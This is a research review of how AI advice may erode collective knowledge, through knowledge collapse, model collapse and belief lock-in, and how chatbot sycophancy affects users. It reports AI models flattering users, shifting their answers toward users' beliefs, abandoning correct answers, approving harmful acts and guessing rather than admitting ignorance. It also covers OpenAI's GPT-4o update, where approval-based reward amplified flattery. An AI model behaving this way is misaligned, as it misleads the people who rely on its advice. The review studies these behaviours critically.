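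Below 4, more precise AI advice lowers the stock, but any community that starts with some knowledge settles at a positive level. Above 4, the outcome depends on how precise the advice is. Up to a critical precision, a community keeps a large stock if it starts above a tipping point and otherwise loses the whole stock. More precise advice raises this tipping point. Past the critical precision, general knowledge vanishes however much the community starts with. Just below the critical precision, people know less even about their own cases, because they have given up more learning than the advice replaces.

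According to Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, professions with mandatory training are less exposed, and AI would erode their shared knowledge without eliminating it.

### Limiting AI's precision or pooling more knowledge

Under a mild technical assumption, long-run welfare in this model rises with the precision of advice up to some point, which is zero for some settings, and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who makes AI advice less precise by adding random noise. The regulator first blocks all advice until the stock of knowledge is safely above the tipping point, then permanently allows advice up to the precision that maximizes long-run welfare.

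The welfare measure counts only where society ends up, so a century of better medical decisions along the way adds nothing to it. This makes it a poor guide for a government that also cares about patients alive now. The margin for error may also be thin. When very many people pool their knowledge, the best precision approaches a fixed fraction of the critical precision, and that fraction is above 80% wherever collapse is a danger. A regulator who set the limit on precision 25% too high could therefore cause a collapse.

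Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no company has a reason to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to define accuracy or check it across borders. They think limits could work in particular professions, which already regulate some kinds of advice. But they prefer the model's other remedy, better pooling.

Pooling always helps in this model. A larger $I$ raises the stock, encourages effort, lowers the tipping point and raises welfare. But the returns diminish. Once the pool is large, each doubling raises the critical precision by the same amount, so pooling alone may not keep up with rapidly improving AI.

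Since $\lambda_G$ and $I$ enter the law of motion only as a product, making it easier to share a lesson works as well as sharing it with more people. AI could make sharing easier. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of an assistant that helps a clinician turn a difficult case into a publishable report. Although AI reduces her effort, it could also increase the shared knowledge that comes from each hour she still puts in.

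### Losing rare ideas

An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), used the term "knowledge collapse" differently, to mean a narrowing of what people know in which common ideas survive and rare ones disappear.

In his simulation, 25 people try to learn the shape of a bell curve that represents all knowledge, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each round, a person can buy a sample from the whole curve, buy an AI sample from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, or buy nothing. The public's estimate of the curve is based on the latest 100 samples. After nine generations, the distance between that estimate and the true curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

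People in the simulation earn more when their sample improves public knowledge, so they have a reason to return to neglected ideas, and they lose less the sooner they notice this. The damage compounds only when new generations replace old ones and the newcomers take existing public knowledge for the whole truth, narrowing their search to match. The effect is minimal when AI samples reach two standard deviations from the centre. So whether easy access to AI answers narrows public knowledge depends heavily on how narrow those answers are, which is an assumption in the simulation rather than a measured result.

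Peterson adapted the idea of model collapse, a term that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Model collapse happens when developers train each new AI model on text that the previous one generated. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some rare idea, and the old model generates a thousand documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the idea, in which case the successor never learns it. Errors also build up. In one example that Peterson reproduces, text about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours by the ninth generation. Under some conditions, adding human-written text at each step can preserve the rare material.

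A chatbot that searches the web can go wrong in a similar way without being retrained. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that answers collapse when the documents a chatbot retrieves are its own earlier writing. Filtering out AI-written text wouldn't fully solve this, because people also repeat chatbots' answers in their own writing. For example, a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and use its list in an article she writes herself.

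A greater variety of AI models might counteract knowledge collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. They then retrained the copies for ten rounds on text the whole group had written, scoring them on how well they predicted human-written Wikipedia text.

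A single model did best at first because the data wasn't split among several models. Groups of four did best on average over ten rounds, and the best group size grew as the researchers counted more rounds. With an AI model nearly three times the size, groups of sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with human text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed which group size did best.

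These AI models are tiny by current standards. In the larger groups, each model trained on less text per round, which can slow the decay by itself. Hodel and West's checks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The experiment measured only how well AI models predict text, so it can't show whether people who use a variety of models know more.

Lock-in depends on whom the advisers learn from. If two advisers each learn from and advise fifty of the hundred people with trust values of 0.11, the multiplier in each group drops from 1.21 to 0.6, and the group can find the truth. If both advisers learn from and advise all hundred, the multiplier doubles to 2.4, or stays at 1.21 if people split their trust between the two. A choice of chatbots is therefore little protection against lock-in if all the companies train on the same people's opinions.

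### How well the assumptions hold

In the lock-in equations, the AI adviser takes its own measurement every round, but this doesn't affect the threshold for lock-in. Good measurements at the start would make the locked-in belief more accurate, but above the threshold, the opinions that the adviser and its users repeat to each other outweigh later measurements. A low $\lambda_1$, which means the adviser gives little weight to users' opinions, prevents lock-in. Developers can train an AI model that way when something other than approval can check its answers, such as software that verifies a proof or runs a program, but they have no such check for moral or political questions.

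The knowledge-collapse model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is now plainly false in mathematics. In 2022, an AI system built by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, an example that Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist.

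Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this in an extension that adds a fixed flow of AI-made knowledge in each period. The stock of knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, though it can get stuck at a low level. In the worked example, people originally contributed 5 per period. If they stopped contributing, an AI flow of 1 would hold the stock at 2.7, and a flow of 5 would fully replace their contributions.

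More precise advice still lowers the stock of knowledge in the model, but the model holds the flow of discoveries fixed while precision rises. If the same technical advances increase both precision and the flow of discoveries, the stock could rise or fall. The model probably overstates the benefit of a discovery because it assumes that everyone learns whatever anyone publishes, and a proof that few people understand adds less to what a community knows.

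The model also leaves out people whose job is to produce general knowledge. A salaried researcher contributes whether or not her work helps with a personal problem, so public funding for research would keep the stock of general knowledge above zero in the same way that AI discoveries would.

Total collapse also depends on the assumption that personal knowledge is useless without general knowledge. But someone can follow a chatbot's instructions for resetting a router without knowing how networks work. If personal knowledge has even a little value on its own, people still make some effort to learn when general knowledge is gone, so the stock of general knowledge cannot stay at zero. Despite these objections, general knowledge could decline for a long time or get stuck at a low level, and either outcome would be harmful.

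In both models, it would help if users discounted what the AI tells them. In the lock-in example, if the adviser's trust in people stays at 0.11, people avoid lock-in once their trust in the adviser falls below about 0.09. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seemed to allow for flattery, but it is harder for users to allow for their own opinions coming back through training, because they can't see how much of an answer came from people like them.

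In the knowledge-collapse model, everyone knows exactly how precise the AI is. Real users who underrated the AI would keep learning for themselves, as if a regulator had limited its precision, and those who overrated it would stop too soon.

But people who distrust everything an AI says lose its good advice too, and a more selective habit may work better. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses Rogers' paradox, an old result about learning by copying others. Copying is easier than learning firsthand, but the more people copy, the fewer find out when the world has changed, and the population can end up no better off than if nobody could copy. Collins and colleagues simulated this with an added AI system that tracks the population's average, and the paradox remained. It disappeared when people could override the AI by learning for themselves after a copied answer failed.

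### What data could tell the models apart

Models like these can produce almost any outcome if they have enough variables. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) links human skill, AI skill, demand for AI answers, and the size and quality of a shared archive. Depending on the parameter values, its model produces healthy growth, stagnation, rebound, oscillation or collapse. The two main models at least make predictions that differ enough to test.

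| | Lock-in (Qiu and colleagues) | Knowledge collapse (Acemoglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People's own learning | Continues but stops mattering | Falls |
| Confidence | Rises while accuracy stalls | Falls along with accuracy |
| Response to strong new evidence | Very small | Large |
| Pooling among more people | Makes lock-in more likely | Always helps |

The two models give different results about pooling because they assume people pool different things. In the knowledge-collapse model, every contribution is new and the community counts it once. In the lock-in model, the adviser can't distinguish new measurements from old opinions that are fed back to it, so it counts some information more than once. An archive that records who observed what, and when, could offer the benefits of a large pool without the double counting.

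The best way to distinguish lock-in from knowledge collapse is to see how people respond to new evidence. People hold a locked-in belief with such high precision that even an excellent study barely changes it. After a knowledge collapse, people know little and are aware of it, so the same study should change their beliefs a lot. Researchers could spend several years following people who rely heavily on AI, ask them questions with known answers, record their confidence, and then show them strong evidence. Poor calibration and little change in belief would point to lock-in, while little knowledge with well-calibrated confidence would point to knowledge collapse.

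Lock-in depends on developers retraining AI models on users' opinions, so the effect should be weak where they don't. Knowledge collapse requires only that AI advice is good enough to replace people's own effort.

Kallel and El Louadi derive further predictions from the knowledge-collapse model. It predicts that people will share less of their reasoning in public where they learn only to solve the problem at hand, and that their behaviour will change less where they must keep learning to maintain a licence or reputation. Their private work may improve at the same time. The AI's advice should eventually get worse in fields where shared knowledge has declined. It would count against the model if advice in heavily affected fields stayed good for long enough, or if people used the time they saved to share knowledge that is harder to acquire.

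Nobody has yet measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times, tracking how much each contributor shares and how many stop contributing. That would show how sharing responds to AI, but the threshold of 4 concerns how effort responds to its payoff, so researchers would still have to infer the second from the first. Activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, but some of the same reasoning may now take place in private chats, so researchers would need to track those too.

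## Tests of how far AI answers follow the user

Researchers can measure how far a real chatbot's answers follow the user without recruiting participants. They ask an AI model a question twice, changing only what the user seems to believe, and compare the answers. For example, Batista and Griffiths say a chatbot is likely to affirm both "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" and the same question with "shorter" in place of "longer". Movies can't be getting both longer and shorter, so a chatbot that agrees each time is following the user.

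Counting agreements misses softer sycophancy. Suppose a man's boss is convinced that a deal will close, but the man has met the clients and is nearly certain that it won't. If he says there is still hope, he has moved towards his boss's view without agreeing with it. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) use this example in *Pander Score* to argue that tests should measure how far an answer moves towards the user's view, and they built such a measure.

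They began with 349 claims about health, history, politics, the paranormal and other subjects. Two AI models wrote about 32 messages on each claim, some in the voice of a sceptic, some of a believer and some of a person with no view. On the claim that the earth is flat, "Debunk this flat earth myth for me" would count as about 10% belief, and "How should I explain to my friends that the earth is flat?" as 80%. The same two models also judged how likely the sender seemed to think the claim was, and how likely the answer made it sound. The researchers threw out messages that contained new evidence, because an answer ought to change when the evidence does. For each claim they then fitted a line:

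$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

Here $v$ is the user's apparent belief, $c$ is the belief that the answer expresses, and $\alpha$ allows for some claims being more plausible than others. The Pander Score is the average $\beta$ multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the answer doesn't depend on the user's belief, and a score of 100 means it moves as far as the user's belief does.

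The researchers tested 18 AI models, and the companies' flagships of August 2026 differed a great deal:

| AI model | Score when the user asks a question | Score when the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| xAI's Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

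Suppose a sceptic gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a believer gives it 80%. If the AI's answer to the sceptic makes the claim sound 10% likely, a score of 7 means that its answer to the believer makes the claim sound 12% likely. A score of 28 means 19%, and a score of 70 means 44%.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. It barely changed when the researchers swapped judges or compared the flagships only on messages to which all of them gave a usable answer. But on questions, every chatbot scored 8 to 22 points higher when one of the two AI models had written the messages than when the other had. That gap is larger than most of the scores in the table's first column. An AI model could also score zero by never changing its answer, since the test doesn't check whether it would respond to good evidence.

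Older tests produced more alarming figures, but they measured something else. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the chatbots changed their answers at rates from 56.7% for ChatGPT to 62.5% for Gemini. Most of the changes were towards a correct answer (see the discussion of delusional spirals). In another 2025 test, by Wang and colleagues, a user stated a wrong answer as an opinion. Batista and Griffiths report that AI models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

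These tests differ too much to show a trend. Conlon and Schwardmann made a fairer comparison by sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 AI models from 17 companies. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. According to Iyer, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

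### Whether careful users get more careful answers

All 18 AI models in the Pander Score test followed the user more closely when she assigned a task than when she asked a question. In one case, the user asked for signage and included an inflated version of a disputed health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the inflated number. Claude Fable 5 also wrote the sign, but corrected the number to the range that research supports. Going along with a premise is often harmless, as when a student wants talking points for one side of a debate, so Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where an accurate answer clearly mattered. A user who first asks whether a claim is true will probably get more correction than one who immediately asks for work that depends on it.

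The user's attitude to disagreement may also affect how often AI models agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages from simulated users who varied in how open they were to being contradicted. Across 14 AI models, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 14.0% for the most open users and 34.2% for the most closed. The open and closed users made different claims, which may explain part of the gap. But human raters also preferred the more agreeable answer more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Preference training could pass this tendency on to models, which would then give the fewest counterarguments to the people least likely to look for them.

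In the tests by Fanous and colleagues, chatbots were most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the user objected with a citation, and most likely to correct a wrong answer when the user bluntly said it was wrong. A user who has misread a paper may therefore get worse answers than one who cites nothing. None of these tests kept the user and the question the same while changing only how much evidence the user asked for, which would be the most direct way to find out whether asking for more evidence gets better answers.

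### Memory, profiles and long conversations

Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. This raised the models' inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

Conversation length alone doesn't seem to increase inappropriate agreement. When a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding came before the question, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.5 points. Conversations of the same length that revealed things about a person raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when that person wasn't the user. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. All these conversations were fixed in advance, so the test could not show whether a chatbot and a user gradually lead each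 other into error.

Tests using real conversations have found similar but less consistent results. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a study chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave AI models this history, or a profile based on it, and asked for advice on personal conflicts. Profiles increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. In a separate test of political explanations, answers moved closer to the student's own views only when the AI model could infer those views.

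AI models can become warmer toward users without deferring to them more. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, when giving open-ended personal advice, most of the nine models it examined offered more emotional validation once they had information about the user, but accepted the user's own account of the problem less often.

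The largest effects come from software that stores short notes about a user and feeds them into later chats. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a misconception in one conversation and later asked a related question. They counted how often an AI model that had originally answered correctly switched to the answer the misconception implied. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it received the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time when it received notes from the memory product Mem0. On science and medicine, the rates were 1.1% with the conversation and 3.5% with the notes.

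The likely reason is that the notes record what the user believes and leave out the reply that corrected her. With Mem0, it hardly mattered whether the assistant had supported the misconception or argued against it, but the user's reaction did matter. When she accepted the correction, the rate on moral dilemmas fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, averaged over the AI models tested. Accurate notes also turned many wrong answers into right ones. The moral results are harder to judge than the scientific ones because an adviser who knows someone's principles might reasonably apply them, though the researchers chose dilemmas on which most people agree. The researchers work at Writer, an AI company. The products they tested are add-ons, so the memory built into ChatGPT may behave differently.

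### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's accounts of its failed GPT-4o update describe how users' approval helped to alter an AI model. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible to try, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the model's shift towards flattery.

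The automated tests before the launch generally gave good results, but none measured sycophancy, which OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, tracking their button clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. This trial relied on the same sort of approval as the new reward signal, so it was a poor way to discover that approval was the problem. OpenAI followed the users' verdict despite the expert testers' misgivings.

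The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. In a longer account published on 2 May, it promised to change how it approves releases. The process would include tests for sycophancy, and behavioural problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch even if metrics were good. OpenAI would also give more weight to expert testers' assessments, let some users try new versions early, and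 announce even subtle updates.

Checking for sycophancy directly is the most convincing of these remedies, because it doesn't depend on what users like. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a person can be happy for years with an adviser who never contradicts her. OpenAI also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. Since user profiles make many AI models more sycophantic, that could bring some of the problem back. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

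### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still set a bad example by bluffing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks AI models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It then calculates how often each model guessed instead of declining, among the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

Suppose one chatbot guesses on 60% of those questions and another on 10%. For every ten questions it gets wrong or declines, the first gives six wrong answers and declines four times, while the second gives one wrong answer and declines nine times. The measure doesn't count the questions a model gets right, so a well-informed model that guesses freely could still make fewer mistakes overall. But the difference matters for users' habits, because someone who often hears "I don't know" has some reason to take the other answers seriously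 and sees that an expert can admit to not knowing.

### A pull towards the middle

Chatbots might also draw users with different opinions towards the same views. John Burn-Murdoch argued this in a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He compared TikTok to the printing press, which gave a voice to people outside the elite, and thought chatbots were more like radio and television, which favoured elites and experts.

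To test the idea, he had chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. He gave half of these users political views based on real respondents and told the other half nothing. Hvylya, a news site that summarised the article, reports that GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all pulled towards the centre-left by similar amounts, while xAI's Grok pulled towards the centre-right. On average, all of them drew hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

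UnHerd harshly criticized the method. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the original opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's, so a user at 10 on a ten-point scale who talks to a chatbot at 6 must end up at 9.2. The formula counts any answer less extreme than the user's view as moderating, whether or not a real person would have changed their mind. The 20% came from a study of AI models that researchers had instructed to persuade people, and ordinary chatbots aren't given that instruction. UnHerd's complaint that he ignored sycophancy is less fair, since he did test chatbots that knew the user's views. His results are best read as a description of where chatbots' answers fall on the political scale, which doesn't depend on the 20%.

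*AI Pandering* appears to contradict him. In this study, simulated users with various political outlooks talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts to different users. The effect was strongest with users who had extreme views.

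Both findings can be true. Suppose a chatbot would normally answer at 5 on the ten-point scale but answers at 7 when it talks to a hardliner at 10. *AI Pandering* would count the shift towards her as pandering. But the answer is still less extreme than her view, so it would count as moderating under Burn-Murdoch's formula. Which description is more useful depends on what she would otherwise have read.

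The similar pull of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek suggests that asking a second chatbot may not provide much of a second opinion. Botas and colleagues compared two Chinese AI models with two American ones on 50 claims that are politically sensitive in China. The answers differed in the expected direction on 38 claims, but the average difference in that direction was only 6 points on a 100-point scale. Agreement on political claims doesn't show that AI models would also offer the same ideas for a novel or a business, where a narrow range of answers might matter more.

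Burn-Murdoch's 20% stands in for how far a real person's opinion moves after reading an answer, which no test of answers can measure. Experts are not good at predicting this either. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers how their chatbot would affect people's choices, and 82% predicted that it would push people with opposite leanings further apart, but it brought them closer together.

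## Experiments on agreement: confidence, belief and choice

Experiments with real users seem to contradict each other. People who discussed a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot became more certain that they were right, but people who consulted one about a decision moved away from the option they first favoured. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

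### Quarrels with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done or plan to do. On open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was wrong. They chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. In a third dataset, the models endorsed 47% of harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

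Cheng and colleagues sum this up as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than people do. The figure looks like an average of the first two gaps, which would make it 49 percentage points. If so, the difference is larger than "49% more often" suggests, since the AI models approved more than twice as often as people on the advice requests. But that approval rate counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and a typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests.

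Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of approval. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or sided with the voters who had blamed them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

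After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The imagined conflicts produced larger differences, of 1.5 to 2 points in people's conviction that they were right and 1 to 1.5 points in their willingness to repair. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain the effect, although the experiments didn't test that.

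Two obvious ways to make the replies less persuasive did not work. Replies in a neutral, machine-like tone swayed people as much as warm ones. People who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but were just as convinced by it.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a follow-up with 2,800 people, tested blunter labels. All participants talked to a sycophantic AI about a dispute. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was not human, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning plus a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. This casts doubt on warning users as a remedy, which had looked promising in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, where a user who knew about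 sycophancy gave each reply less weight.

### How much of the effect comes from the critical AI

The experiments on quarrels can't show how much agreement itself affected people, because they had no neutral comparison. A gap of 1.04 points might mean that approval made people more certain, that disapproval made them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, the conflicts were real and nobody knows who was at fault, so greater certainty wasn't necessarily a mistake.

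Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those with an AI talked to it every other day. Users of the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging AI, but no more certain than users of the neutral one.

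So the critical AI probably produced a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. It is hard to say how much, because the two teams asked different questions and because people may hear neutral replies as approval. If they do, a neutral AI is itself slightly sycophantic, and using it as the comparison makes the effect of sycophancy look smaller than it is.

The three-week study did find a change in whom people turn to for personal advice. Participants still preferred friends and family to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Users of the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with them. These shifts are small, but they matter because a friend who knows both people in a quarrel is one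 of the few sources of information the user hasn't already given the chatbot.

Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use an AI model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*), so brief experiments may understate the harm. The three-week study supports this only in part. Users felt more understood over time, but their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. Unlike many commercial chatbots, the study's software carried nothing over from one conversation to the next.

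Published criticism of Cheng and colleagues has focused on their comparison of AI models with people. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is right, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral judge. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because users often expect such neutrality from AI, and paid online raters gave similar results. It is still unknown whether a chatbot is more approving than a close friend. Meng's objection does not apply to the three experiments, because they compared one AI with another.

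### Selected evidence matters more than flattery

An agreeable chatbot can praise a user and can show her only the evidence for her side. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on how such chatbots affect political opinions. In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o about gun control. One group's chatbot was told to validate their views, another's was told to challenge them, and a third group's had no instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

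According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without instructions caused no significant increase. These effects are small, and their size depends heavily on the baseline. If the researchers had compared the validating chatbot only with the challenging one, as in the experiments on quarrels, they would have reported a difference in extremity of about 5 points, nearly half of it due to the challenging chatbot.

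People who talked to the validating chatbot also became more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such rise compared with their neutral AI, even after three weeks.

The third experiment, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, tested validation with and without facts. Its 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots either validated or challenged participants' views, and some gave facts while others only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people whose views were validated ended up with more extreme attitudes than people whose views were challenged. Without facts, the two groups did not differ. Validation did make the conversation more enjoyable.

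Batista and Griffiths' number game, in which any three even numbers obeyed the rule, points the same way. It tested three chatbots besides the default one and the one that offered random sets:

| What the chatbot did | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Offered random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Offered sets that broke the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the player, with no instructions on which sets to offer | 11.8% |
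| Offered sets that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Followed no special instructions | 5.9% |

Players whose chatbot praised them effusively did no worse than players with the default chatbot and may have done better, although the paper reports no test of that difference. The harm seems to have come from the chatbots' choice of examples. The default chatbot's examples were about as unhelpful as those from a chatbot instructed to confirm every guess.

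Batista and Griffiths predicted that players would find the rule more often if the chatbot showed them sets that contradicted their guess than if it showed them sets that fitted it. They did, by 5.7 points, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The groups differed much more clearly in confidence, which rose by 9.5 points among players who saw fitting sets, fell by 20.6 among those who saw contradicting sets, and fell by 56.8 among those who saw random sets. Most players in the random group still hadn't found the rule at the end, but they were much less sure of their wrong answers.

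Surprisingly, random sets worked better than sets chosen to contradict the player. This may be because a tailored counterexample rules out only the current guess, though the experiment didn't test this. A player who thinks the numbers go up by two and then sees 2-8-14 can switch to "they go up in equal steps". A jumbled set such as 14-2-8 rules out both ideas.

Players also dropped out at different rates. In the random group, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw only fitting sets. If frustrated players were more likely to quit, the random group's results look better than they should. But this can't explain the main result. Even if a fifth of that group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still be about 24%, four times that of the default group. A more serious limitation is that a five-minute puzzle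 with nothing at stake may not resemble a question the player cares about.

### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann gave each participant ten of thirty decision tasks and asked which way they were leaning on each. In one task, participants had $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double but had a one in ten chance of getting lost. Other tasks involved investing in a fund, working out a tax bill or judging a policy that raises both incomes and prices. After stating a leaning, participants either decided at once, talked for up to four minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

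The ChatGPT-like chatbot tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat, and chatting narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only a question about the price of coffee showed even a marginally significant widening.

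Part of this convergence may be an artefact, because three of the tasks offered only two options. When someone already leans towards one option, confusion can only move her towards the other. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' certainty about which option was better, the overall shrinkage fell to 0.13 standard deviations, which is still convergence, contrary to most experts' forecasts.

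When the chatbot was instructed to boost people's confidence, 77% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, up from 62%. This extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice. People no longer converged, but they still didn't move significantly further apart than those who had no chat.

Whether convergence is good depends on the task. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so people were learning something. There is no correct answer to how much to give a stranger, so agreement there might be wisdom or mere conformity. People became more confident in their decisions on both kinds of task, but only the gain in accuracy can justify added confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgement, but their evidence is much stronger for questions about tax bills than for decisions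 about how much to give.

The setting may also have increased the chatbot's influence. Participants could earn a small bonus for engaging with the conversation, so they may have paid more attention than a hurried user would. The chatbot's instructions said it was taking part in a study, but removing that information barely changed how sycophantic its opening replies were.

### Why the results differ

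| Experiment | Comparison | Effect of the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Personal quarrels | An AI that disapproved | People surer they were right and less willing to make amends |
| Political opinions | A chat about pets | More extreme views with instructions to agree, no significant rise without them |
| Number game | Random examples | More confidence and fewer correct answers |
| Thirty decisions | No chat | Opposite sides closer together, or no clear change with extra sycophancy |

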